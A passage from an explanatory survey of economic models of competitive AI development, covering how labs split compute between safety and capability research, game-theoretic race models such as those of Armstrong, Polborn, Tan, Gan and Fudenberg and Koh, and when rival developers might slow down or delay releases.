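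It is also not always best to help the more cautious developer. A moderate discount for that developer can lead its rival to cut safety, and the extra caution may not make up for this. In some of the examples, helping the less cautious developer was safer, because its larger lead reduced the pressure on it and the cautious rival did not cut safety as much in response. These findings come from a finite set of parameter values and are not general proofs.

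Nobody has good measurements of α or θ for the most serious risks. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which helpful chatbots and harmless ones improved similarly as they grew larger. These results are mildly encouraging for ordinary safety, but they are weak evidence about keeping control of agents that work unsupervised for days. We therefore cannot use the model to determine whether today's rapid growth in compute makes developers more or less safe.

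### When safety research competes for chips

Developers in the Jensen model can always buy more compute, so the safety research itself costs only money. Real labs often cannot get all the chips they want. Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand for compute has historically exceeded its available capacity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a lab that must divide its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra safety research delays new capabilities if its chips come from capability research, but not if they come from customers.

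Moving compute from capability research to safety research may cause only a fairly small delay, because research does not slow down in proportion to the compute it loses. Gan assumes that halving capability research's share of compute slows it by about 29 percent. In the main example, a lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. It starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Moving one percentage point from capability to safety delays the lab by a little over three days. Even if research slowed in proportion to compute, the delay would be only four or five days.

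| Source of extra safety compute | Safety share | Longest delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra | 5.0% | None | 75% |
| Customers | 14.8% | None | 58% |
| Capability research | 14.3% | 1.2 months | 55% |

The 75 percent starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the benefit of safety research is also an assumption. The estimate of the delay depends less on such judgments. Nearly tripling safety research would delay this lab by just over a month out of 18. That is about a quarter of the average gap between closed and open models, so a typical open developer would probably not catch up. But if two leading developers were nearly tied, a month could determine which one releases the better model first.

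Taking chips from customers also hurts a developer in a race, because some of those customers would go to a rival and their payments help to buy the next chips. Gan's model does not capture this because it has only one lab and represents competition as a limit on how late each capability may arrive. But some safety research also improves capabilities, and moving compute to that research causes less delay than the table suggests.

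### What developers spend on safety

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most detailed public figure. About 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20 went to safety. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety here included alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and evaluations. For research led by AI agents, safety's share of compute was 12 percent.

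Even a small share can be a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Gan calculates from the prospectus that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took 73 percent of the third quarter's spending, 6 percent of it would be about $440 million. The true figure may be lower, because the 73 percent also includes free users and other internal work.

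The 6 percent figure may understate Anthropic's safety effort. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, the company counted work as capability work if it helped both safety and capability equally. Some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. The figure covers only research and development, so it leaves out the compute used to filter customers' requests.

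But the figure comes from one week of best-effort labels, and a large training run in another week could change it considerably. Anthropic also manages its compute as a single pool rather than planning it by workload. Other labs could publish similar numbers, but they have no standard method for calculating them, so a lab reporting 10 percent might be doing less safety work than one reporting 6 percent.

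Labels that separate safety work from capability work would become less reliable if limits depended on them. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) warn that a company could redescribe its work to avoid a limit on capability research, so they would count doubtful cases as capability work. Lifland (2026) proposes regular disclosures checked by outside auditors in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size may be small enough to enforce a cap on capability research, but it is about as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

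Safety pledges can be as hard to interpret as measurements. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. The pledge did not cover later compute, so if OpenAI's compute tripled every year, roughly the growth rate You finds for its spending, the pledged amount would have equaled less than 1 percent of its compute by mid-2026. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

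We know even less about staff. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs together, but it does not list safety separately. Published papers are a poor substitute for spending figures. Commenters on the forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* object that labs rarely publish their work on frontier capabilities, which makes safety look like a larger share of their research than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of other science, which makes its safety share look smaller.

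Of the things safety work uses up, time matters most to the racing argument, but developers disclose little about how much they lose. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep up, but it doesn't give the total time lost. Other evidence, covered later, suggests that some developers have shortened their testing.

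None of these figures alone shows that developers spend too little on safety, because that depends on how much risk another dollar or week would remove. Anthropic expects its measurements would change if the labs coordinated on slowing down. It does not say how the safety share would change, but the comment suggests that competition affects how the company uses its compute today.

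## The argument that racing developers spend too little on safety

The economic argument that racing developers do too little safety work is based on their incentives rather than on records of their spending. It has four premises: safety work slows a developer down, the leader wins a large prize, others would bear part of the harm from a catastrophe, and developers cannot hold one another to a promise to be careful. If all four are true, each developer does less safety work than they would agree on if they decided together, even if they all understand the danger.

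Suppose three equal developers each have 100 at stake. Existing business accounts for 80 of this, and the other 20 is the value of a one-in-three chance of winning a prize of 60. Each developer can skip a month of tests. Skipping adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. It also adds three points to the developer's own chance of the prize and takes 1.5 points from each rival's.

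A developer that skips the tests while its rivals run them raises its chance of winning the prize of 60 by 3 percentage points, an expected gain of 1.8. It also raises the chance of losing 100 by 1 point, an expected loss of 1, for a net gain of 0.8. Each rival loses 1.9, with 1 from the extra danger and 0.9 from a smaller chance of the prize. The gains and losses are almost the same for a developer whose rivals have already skipped their tests, so skipping is a dominant strategy. When all three skip, their gains in the race cancel out and the danger rises by 3 points, which costs each of them about 3.

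The result needs all four premises. If the tests took no time, a developer would gain nothing by skipping them. If the prize were 30, with the total stake still at 100, a developer that skipped the tests would gain 0.9 and lose 1. A developer liable for its rivals' losses as well as its own would count the extra danger as 3, more than the 1.8 it could gain. If the three developers could sign an enforceable contract to run the tests, each would sign it and keep its 100.

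The 3 that each developer loses is a shortfall from the coordinated benchmark, not from the social optimum.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Most later papers that model the AI race refer back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), by three Oxford researchers. Its model replaces the single month of tests with a choice among all levels of safety.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers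 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill counts toward a team's score. Cutting safety can raise that score by at most 1, so when µ is large, skill usually decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The cost comes from the races it would have won anyway. It wins those with probability 1/n, and it now wins them with less safety, so it loses d/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

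s = µ / (e × n)

or full safety if this is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, safety is one half and so is the chance of disaster. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The gain from cutting safety is the same however many teams there are, but a team's own safety matters only if it wins, and in a crowded race it seldom does.

If each of n teams knows only its own skill, a team with skill x chooses a safety level of s = x / (en − e + 1), where e is the enmity between teams, so the weaker teams take larger risks. If everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team wins, but it has to cut safety enough to deter the second team from overtaking it. If the leader has a safety level of s and a lead in skill of Δ, the second team can overtake only by going below a safety level of s − Δ, which would earn it about s − Δ on average. Letting the leader win earns it s × (1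 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the winner is less safe when its lead is smaller. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

The table applies their formulas to some examples, each of which changes one number from the row above.

| Teams | Enmity | Weight of skill (µ) | Disaster risk, skill unknown | Own skill known | All skill public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
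| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is always safer when teams feel less enmity toward each other or when skill matters more. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but makes it safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then likely to be a very skilled team with no need to take risks. With a skill weight (µ) of 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

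In every row, risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But in their model even the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* assumes that a small lead only improves the odds, and finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. Frontier labs release models so often that they already know roughly where the others stand, and the leaders are close together. Greater secrecy might well reduce the pressure on them, though it would also make any agreement harder to check.

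Enmity is easier to influence than skill. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same framework to companies. It suggests that a company may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first is worth little or if a disaster would damage an economy it depends on. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, moderate enmity keeps a state that is behind from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

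### Whether more developers make the race worse

In Armstrong's model, adding teams does not make any team less skilled. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

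When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 70 percent chance of working, in which case the firm that builds it gains 100, and a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300. The expected value of building it is 70 − 90 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it expects −90, and joining the race with a one-in-ten chance of winning improves this to −83. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could be why some executives warn the public about AI while spending billions to build it.

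Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They also reduce the risk of catastrophe if the number of firms is below a critical threshold, but increase it if there are more firms than that. A limit on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in an industry with only a few developers.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about crowding. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its system. A looser system is more powerful, but the loosest one in the industry determines the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer's odds of winning are proportional to its looseness raised to a power α, which measures how decisive a small advantage is.

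The table uses the formula from Polborn's example, in which risk rises in proportion to looseness. It shows the safest equilibrium in each case when the prize is worth a tenth of what a developer loses in a catastrophe.

| Developers | Catastrophe risk, α = 3 | Catastrophe risk, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Safety is worst when two developers compete. With more rivals, a developer that relaxes safety slightly is less likely to change who wins, but it would lose just as much in a catastrophe. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead." A single developer would be safer than any group of competitors because it has nobody to beat.

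The models differ on how much of the danger a developer controls. In Armstrong's model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a team with many rivals has little reason to think its own care will matter. In Polborn's, a developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the danger by the full amount, however many rivals it has. Real AI could resemble either, depending on whether a catastrophe is likely to start at any careless lab or only at the leading one. The models therefore give no general reason to merge labs once there are several, although they all imply that a race is more dangerous than a single developer with no rivals.

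### A shared loss that drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that when two rivals are both ready to deploy AGI, fear of a catastrophe, however large, would not make both of them stop. In the model, deploying costs I. The AGI is safe with probability q, in which case it is worth V to whoever deployed it first and nothing to the other. If it is unsafe, both lose D.

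Leader's payoff: qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower's payoff: −(1 − q)D

A rival deploys when leading is better than following. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same either way, so its size doesn't affect the decision, and the rival deploys whenever V is above I/q. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only when V is above (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Between these two values is what Tan calls the *suicide region*, where both rivals would prefer that nobody deployed, but both hurry to deploy first.

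For example, if I is 10, D is 200 and q is 80 percent, the rivals deploy whenever V is above 12.5, although the leader expects a net gain only above 62.5. At V = 40, the leader expects 32 − 40 − 10 = −18 and the follower expects −40, so leading is still better. If D doubles to 400, the break-even value rises to 112.5, but the rivals still deploy above 12.5. Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race just by making everyone more afraid.

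A developer that trusts itself more than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose D is 200 and the developer believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent. Letting the rival go first adds 20 to the developer's expected loss. Since deployment costs only 10, the developer would deploy even a system that earned nothing.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that somebody will deploy no matter what this developer does. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that if one rival holds back, the other will too, and nobody deploys. With D at 200 and V at 40, the expected loss from holding back is then 40 percent of 40, or 16, which is less than the leader's loss of 18. With D at 400, even a 30 percent chance is enough, because the expected loss is 56 from holding back and 58 from leading. So when the rival may also hold back, a larger catastrophe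 makes restraint easier, as most people would expect. Tan's result therefore describes the last days of a race well if the rivals no longer expect restraint from each other. It is a weaker guide to the years before, when a developer's choices can still affect what its rivals do.

Tan suggests two ways to close the suicide region. The first is a penalty on the leader alone, so that it does not cancel out. To make the leader count both rivals' losses, the penalty would have to be twice D, more than any company could pay if D were a global disaster. Tan would therefore require developers to deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deployed without a safety certificate. The second is to share the prize. In the example with D at 200, giving the follower 44 percent of the value would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two rivals together.

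### How large the effect could be

Gan tries to measure these incentives in the paper on prizes and shared hazard. It covers the same 18-month period as Gan's study of safety compute, which ends with AI outperforming top human experts, but it has three competing labs. Each lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety and chooses how much to devote to capability research. Half of the industry's value at the end of the period goes to one lab as a prize. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning it.

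The main calculation determines how much hazard a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For three labs acting together, the threshold is 0.25 percent, which offsets a month's discounting at 3 percent a year. The prize does not affect this threshold, because one of them will win it anyway. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard, so it needs three times as much, 0.75 percent, to offset discounting. It needs another 7.5 percent to offset its lower chance of winning the prize, so it refuses any delay that removes less than about 8.3 percent.

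| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

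Under a common rule, every lab must use the same research share, set to maximize their joint payoff. This rule almost stops capability research for years. Milder cuts don't cause much delay, because compute doubles every six months in the model and a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each stage. For example, halving the research share lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.

Removing the reward for speed first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If each lab instead starts by counting all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the reward then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both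 orders, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap and the shared hazard for 35 percent.

### Where Gan's result weakens

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan assumed the size of the prize, so none of these numbers was estimated from data about real labs. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it does not provide independent evidence that they do.

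The result is weaker when AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. The contest then accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, so the shared hazard matters more. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to push the labs past 50 percent research without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although these are not estimates for a full-speed race.

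The results also depend on the length of the period. If it is shorter than about 13 months, labs don't settle at 50 percent research at any strength of contest. At the original strength, they race even harder and put 95 percent of their compute into research. If the contest is weaker, with a head start half as valuable, racing labs use 8 percent of their compute for research and the risk falls to 49 percent.

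The most important assumption may be that safety researchers learn quickly. If they learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous AI models, and even a rule common to all labs would not slow them. Labs in the model also earn no revenue from customers during the period, so, unlike real labs, they lose no money by moving chips from customers to research.

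Gan's version supports the view that having more labs in the race makes it more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that the industry's danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each lab takes a smaller share of that danger into account as more labs join. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

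Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. When the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's business, rivals may instead speed up in response to modest restraint.

Greater safety effort also reduces risk less than it otherwise would, because labs respond by racing faster. If every lab raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs put all their remaining compute into research and the risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan concludes that the safety audits in the White House accord could lower the risk without slowing the race.

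Open publication is the surprising exception. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and there would be no race. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so a lab would weigh all the danger it added against its own gain from arriving sooner. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Actual open models fall far short of this ideal because developers release them after a delay and keep some research private, while foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. The theoretical model also counts only a loss of control over AI as a catastrophe, so it leaves out the harm that criminals could do with published AI models.

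### Objections to the premises

The premise that safety work slows developers down is false when that work improves the product and so pays for itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), on whether insurers could help regulate frontier AI, predicts that fierce competition will encourage considerable spending to prevent many types of accident, but not on research into catastrophic risks that are unlikely and enormous. Customers soon notice when a chatbot invents facts, but they cannot tell whether a lab's tests have cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. This objection therefore limits the argument to rare and severe harms, which are the harms covered in the race models.

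The best objection to the premise that the prize is large is that followers catch up within months. *Against racing to AGI* adds that governments may overestimate what they would gain by racing, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too. A smaller prize reduces the pressure, but in Polborn's model two developers still reach a 42 percent risk for a prize worth a tenth of their potential loss, because a system that is 1 percent looser has 35 percent better odds of winning. The premise should therefore be about how much a developer gains from a little extra speed, which depends on both the size of the prize and how easily a small lead wins it. If skipping a month of tests added 15 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning instead of three, a prize of 7 would be enough to tempt it.

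Executives would not escape a catastrophe, so they may take it seriously even if they ignore everyone else's losses. In the opening example, a developer with 200 at stake would lose 2 by skipping the tests and gain only 1.8. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, took the danger seriously when colleagues suggested that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He later wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. But he was prepared to go ahead if the probability was below about three in a million.

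This is a strong objection to the idea that rational developers must always race, but it is weaker when developers disagree about the danger. In the opening example, a developer that believes skipping the tests adds only a tenth of a point of risk expects to gain 1.8 and lose 0.1 by skipping them. In Polborn's model, the developer most willing to trade safety for victory sets the level of risk for everyone, because the others gain nothing by being more careful. The risk may therefore remain high even if most executives are cautious.

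Whether developers can bind one another depends on law and politics, so it could change. Each of the three developers in the example would support a law requiring everyone to run the tests, because it would keep 100 instead of 97. UChicago Harris makes a similar point about real companies, which may ask for regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Developers that can observe one another for long enough may also restrain themselves without a law, since each can threaten to speed up again if a rival does.

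## When competing developers slow down without being forced

In most models of the race, each developer chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot threaten to speed up again if a rival does. If developers can see what their rivals are doing and have time to respond, this threat makes restraint possible even for companies that care only about profit.

### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

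In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A company's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the safety threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because the existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up.

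A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If both race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep exactly to the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at g(α − β). For a company that discounts the future at rate r, each dollar of current yearly profit is then worth

Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

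Both race: 1 / (r + h − (α − β))

Here h is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the real, possibly rising, danger. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that the companies give up by pacing. If g is 0.4 and α − β is 0.1, this growth equals 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. With time measured in years, both companies prefer to pace together if racing carries a hazard of at least 0.06, or about a 6 percent chance of disaster a year.

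As in the prisoner's dilemma, this shared preference is not enough to make pacing an equilibrium. But if progress is fully visible, pacing can be an equilibrium whenever both companies prefer it, because each can see the other speed up and respond. For example, each could pace as long as the other does, and race forever once either breaks away. A company that broke away would then get the value of racing, which is lower than the value of pacing.

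Racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. The table assumes that α is 0.3 and β is 0.2.

| Equilibrium | Effective hazard if g = 0.4 | Effective hazard if g = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | Below 0.06 | Below 0.03 |
| Racing or pacing | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Only pacing | Above 0.18 | Above 0.09 |

The upper boundary is (1 − g)α. It is derived from the choice facing a company slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up, but it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and its rival does not slow down in return. When the hazard is above this boundary, even a short period of safety is worth the lost growth, so it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to race.

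Between the two boundaries, the companies are in a stag hunt like the one in the second payoff table, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing earned only about 1.5 percent less than it would have by racing. Even that small loss is enough to keep the leader racing if it doesn't expect its rival to slow down too.

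Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster or the hazard is higher. Patience also helps if the danger grows during the race, because a patient company gives more weight to later years. But if the danger rises slowly as the gap between capabilities and safety widens, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

Companies may also keep racing if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, because pausing would mean giving up years of growth while most of the danger remained. Pacing also requires the leader to let its rival catch up before the two advance together. A lab with a four-month lead might accept this more readily than one with a two-year lead.

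Cooperation between the companies can be unsafe for everyone else. When α is 0.3, r is 0.15 and the hazard is a constant 0.1, both companies can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing.

### How long a company can hide a sprint

The analysis so far assumes that each company sees its rival's progress immediately, but a lab can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a model becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. A company that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds.

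With α at 0.3, β at 0.2, g at 0.4 and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the longest lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium is as follows:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | None |
| 0.065 | 4.5 months |
| 0.07 | 9 months |
| 0.10 | 3.2 years |
| 0.18 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.07, pacing is worth 9.09 times a company's current yearly profit, and open racing is worth 8.33 times. Each month of secrecy adds one month of current profit to the value of racing, so cheating becomes more profitable than pacing if it stays secret for more than about nine months. By then the cheater has a lead equal to more than five months of full-speed work, which its rival cannot take away by racing in response.

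These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the acceptable lag depends heavily on how dangerous the companies think racing is. If they consider it only slightly worse than pacing, even a few months of secrecy could break the arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, could shorten the lag by working inside the companies and reporting on models before release.

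### How far rivals go before they stop

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies two companies that advance at full speed until they stop, and cannot restart. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, not from using it, so it ends when both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the final level of technology lies between two bounds.

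The lower bound is the point at which a company would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper bound is the point at which it would stop if it always believed that its rival was about to stop. A company with this belief would overestimate the profit from continuing, because it would ignore its rival's further progress. If even such an optimistic company would stop, a real one can stop too, knowing that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on. The argument also works with more than two companies.

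In one example, the total prize grows at a rate of 0.3 a year as the technology advances, and a company that is one year ahead gets 73 percent of it. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4. If two companies are level, either one can raise its own profit at a rate of 0.8 by going further, with 0.3 coming from the larger prize and 0.5 from a larger share of it. The upper bound is the point where the hazard also reaches 0.8. Two companies deciding together would ignore the 0.5, because one's gain in share is the other's loss, and would stop when the hazard reached 0.3.

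| Stopping point | Years of racing | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 78% |

Perfect visibility therefore prevents an endless race in this model, but the companies still go much further than they would if they decided together. The result differs from the model with pacing partly because these companies cannot resume development, so neither can restrain the other by threatening to restart. Fudenberg and Koh expect that such threats could make it possible to stop earlier, but could also sustain races beyond the upper bound.

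The result also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If the most advanced system already built keeps creating risk, a company compares its growth in profit with the increase in hazard divided by the sum of r and the current hazard. Suppose r is 0.05 and another year of development would add 0.01 to the hazard. At a current hazard of 0.05, the company stops if the extra year would raise its profit by less than 10 percent. At a current hazard of 0.25, it stops only if the gain is below about 3 percent, because it has less expected future profit to lose. If further development would not increase the hazard, even a severe danger would not stop the race.

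### Slow news and doubtful rivals

If its rival is slow to notice, the company that stops first falls behind while the rival keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing forever can be an equilibrium if detection is slow enough. In their numerical example, racing causes a disaster after one year on average, and detection would have to take more than 15 years on average for racing forever to be an equilibrium. With a 15-year average delay, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of noticing the stop before a disaster, but stopping is still just worthwhile because a safe stop by both companies is worth about 8.5 times as much as racing forever.

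When detection is faster than this, both companies eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so both may go past the upper bound while they wait. This overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

Doubt about the rival can do more damage. Suppose each company thinks there is some chance that the other will never stop, whatever it sees. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, there are three zones of trust.

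| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither company ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or neither may ever stop |
| Above 17% | Two willing companies probably stop |

In the middle zone, a company will stop on an agreed date but will not stop first. Above 17 percent, it gains by stopping first if its rival would probably not stop otherwise. The chance that two willing companies race forever then falls quickly as trust rises, and is at most about 1 percent if each is two-thirds sure that the other is willing.

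These thresholds are low because racing is so deadly in this example. Trust would also be harder with several rivals. If a developer has four rivals and thinks each is 90 percent likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four will stop is only 66 percent.

Faster detection can help or hurt. It encourages a company to stop first, because its rival will respond sooner, but it also tempts a company to ignore an agreed date and keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. With trust at about 8 percent, stopping together is possible if detection takes more than 2.3 years on average. If detection takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the temptation to wait for confirmation rules out stopping together, and both companies race forever. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. If trust is below about 5 percent, even instant detection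 doesn't make stopping first worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh describe the rival that never stops as irrational, but a rational developer that considers AI safe would also never stop. Developers may therefore need to know how dangerous their rivals believe AI is, as well as how fast they are moving. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if all their competitors paused, which is some evidence of willingness, although such statements are easy to make.

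### Releasing early and waiting for a rival

A developer also has to decide when to release a product it has already built. Choi and colleagues study this choice in a two-period model with two companies. Each can release its product immediately and find out whether it is safe, or test it privately and release it later. A company can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, but only after paying for the harm done in the first period.

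Suppose each product has an independent 10 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 10. A company that releases now therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1). If private tests are perfect, both companies would do best to wait.

But a company that releases first keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives. Suppose it keeps 60 percent. The extra tenth of the market matters if both products are safe, which has a probability of 81 percent, so it is worth 0.081. If its rival waits, a company that releases now gains 0.081 but loses 0.1, so it prefers to wait. If its rival releases now, the company loses only 0.05 by releasing too, because the two share the first-period loss. It also avoids falling behind, which is worth 0.081, so it releases.

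It is therefore an equilibrium for both companies to wait, and also for both to release early. Each company is 0.05 worse off in the second case, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the first mover keeps 65 percent of the market, its advantage is worth about 0.12, and each company releases early whatever the other does.

Companies have more reason to release early when their technology is similar. If the first mover keeps 62 percent, two companies whose products have independent flaws can still agree to wait. But if the products share exactly the same flaws, the chance that both are safe rises from 81 to 90 percent. The first mover is then more likely to face a competitor later, which makes its advantage worth more and early release the dominant strategy.

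Shared flaws can also have the opposite effect when private tests are imperfect, because a company can learn about its own product by watching its rival's. Suppose the products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 12 percent chance that they are unsafe. Tests catch an unsafe product 80 percent of the time, and the first mover keeps 55 percent of the market. The payoffs over both periods are as follows, with A's first.

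| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.16, 0.40 |
| **A waits** | 0.40, 0.16 | 0.22, 0.22 |

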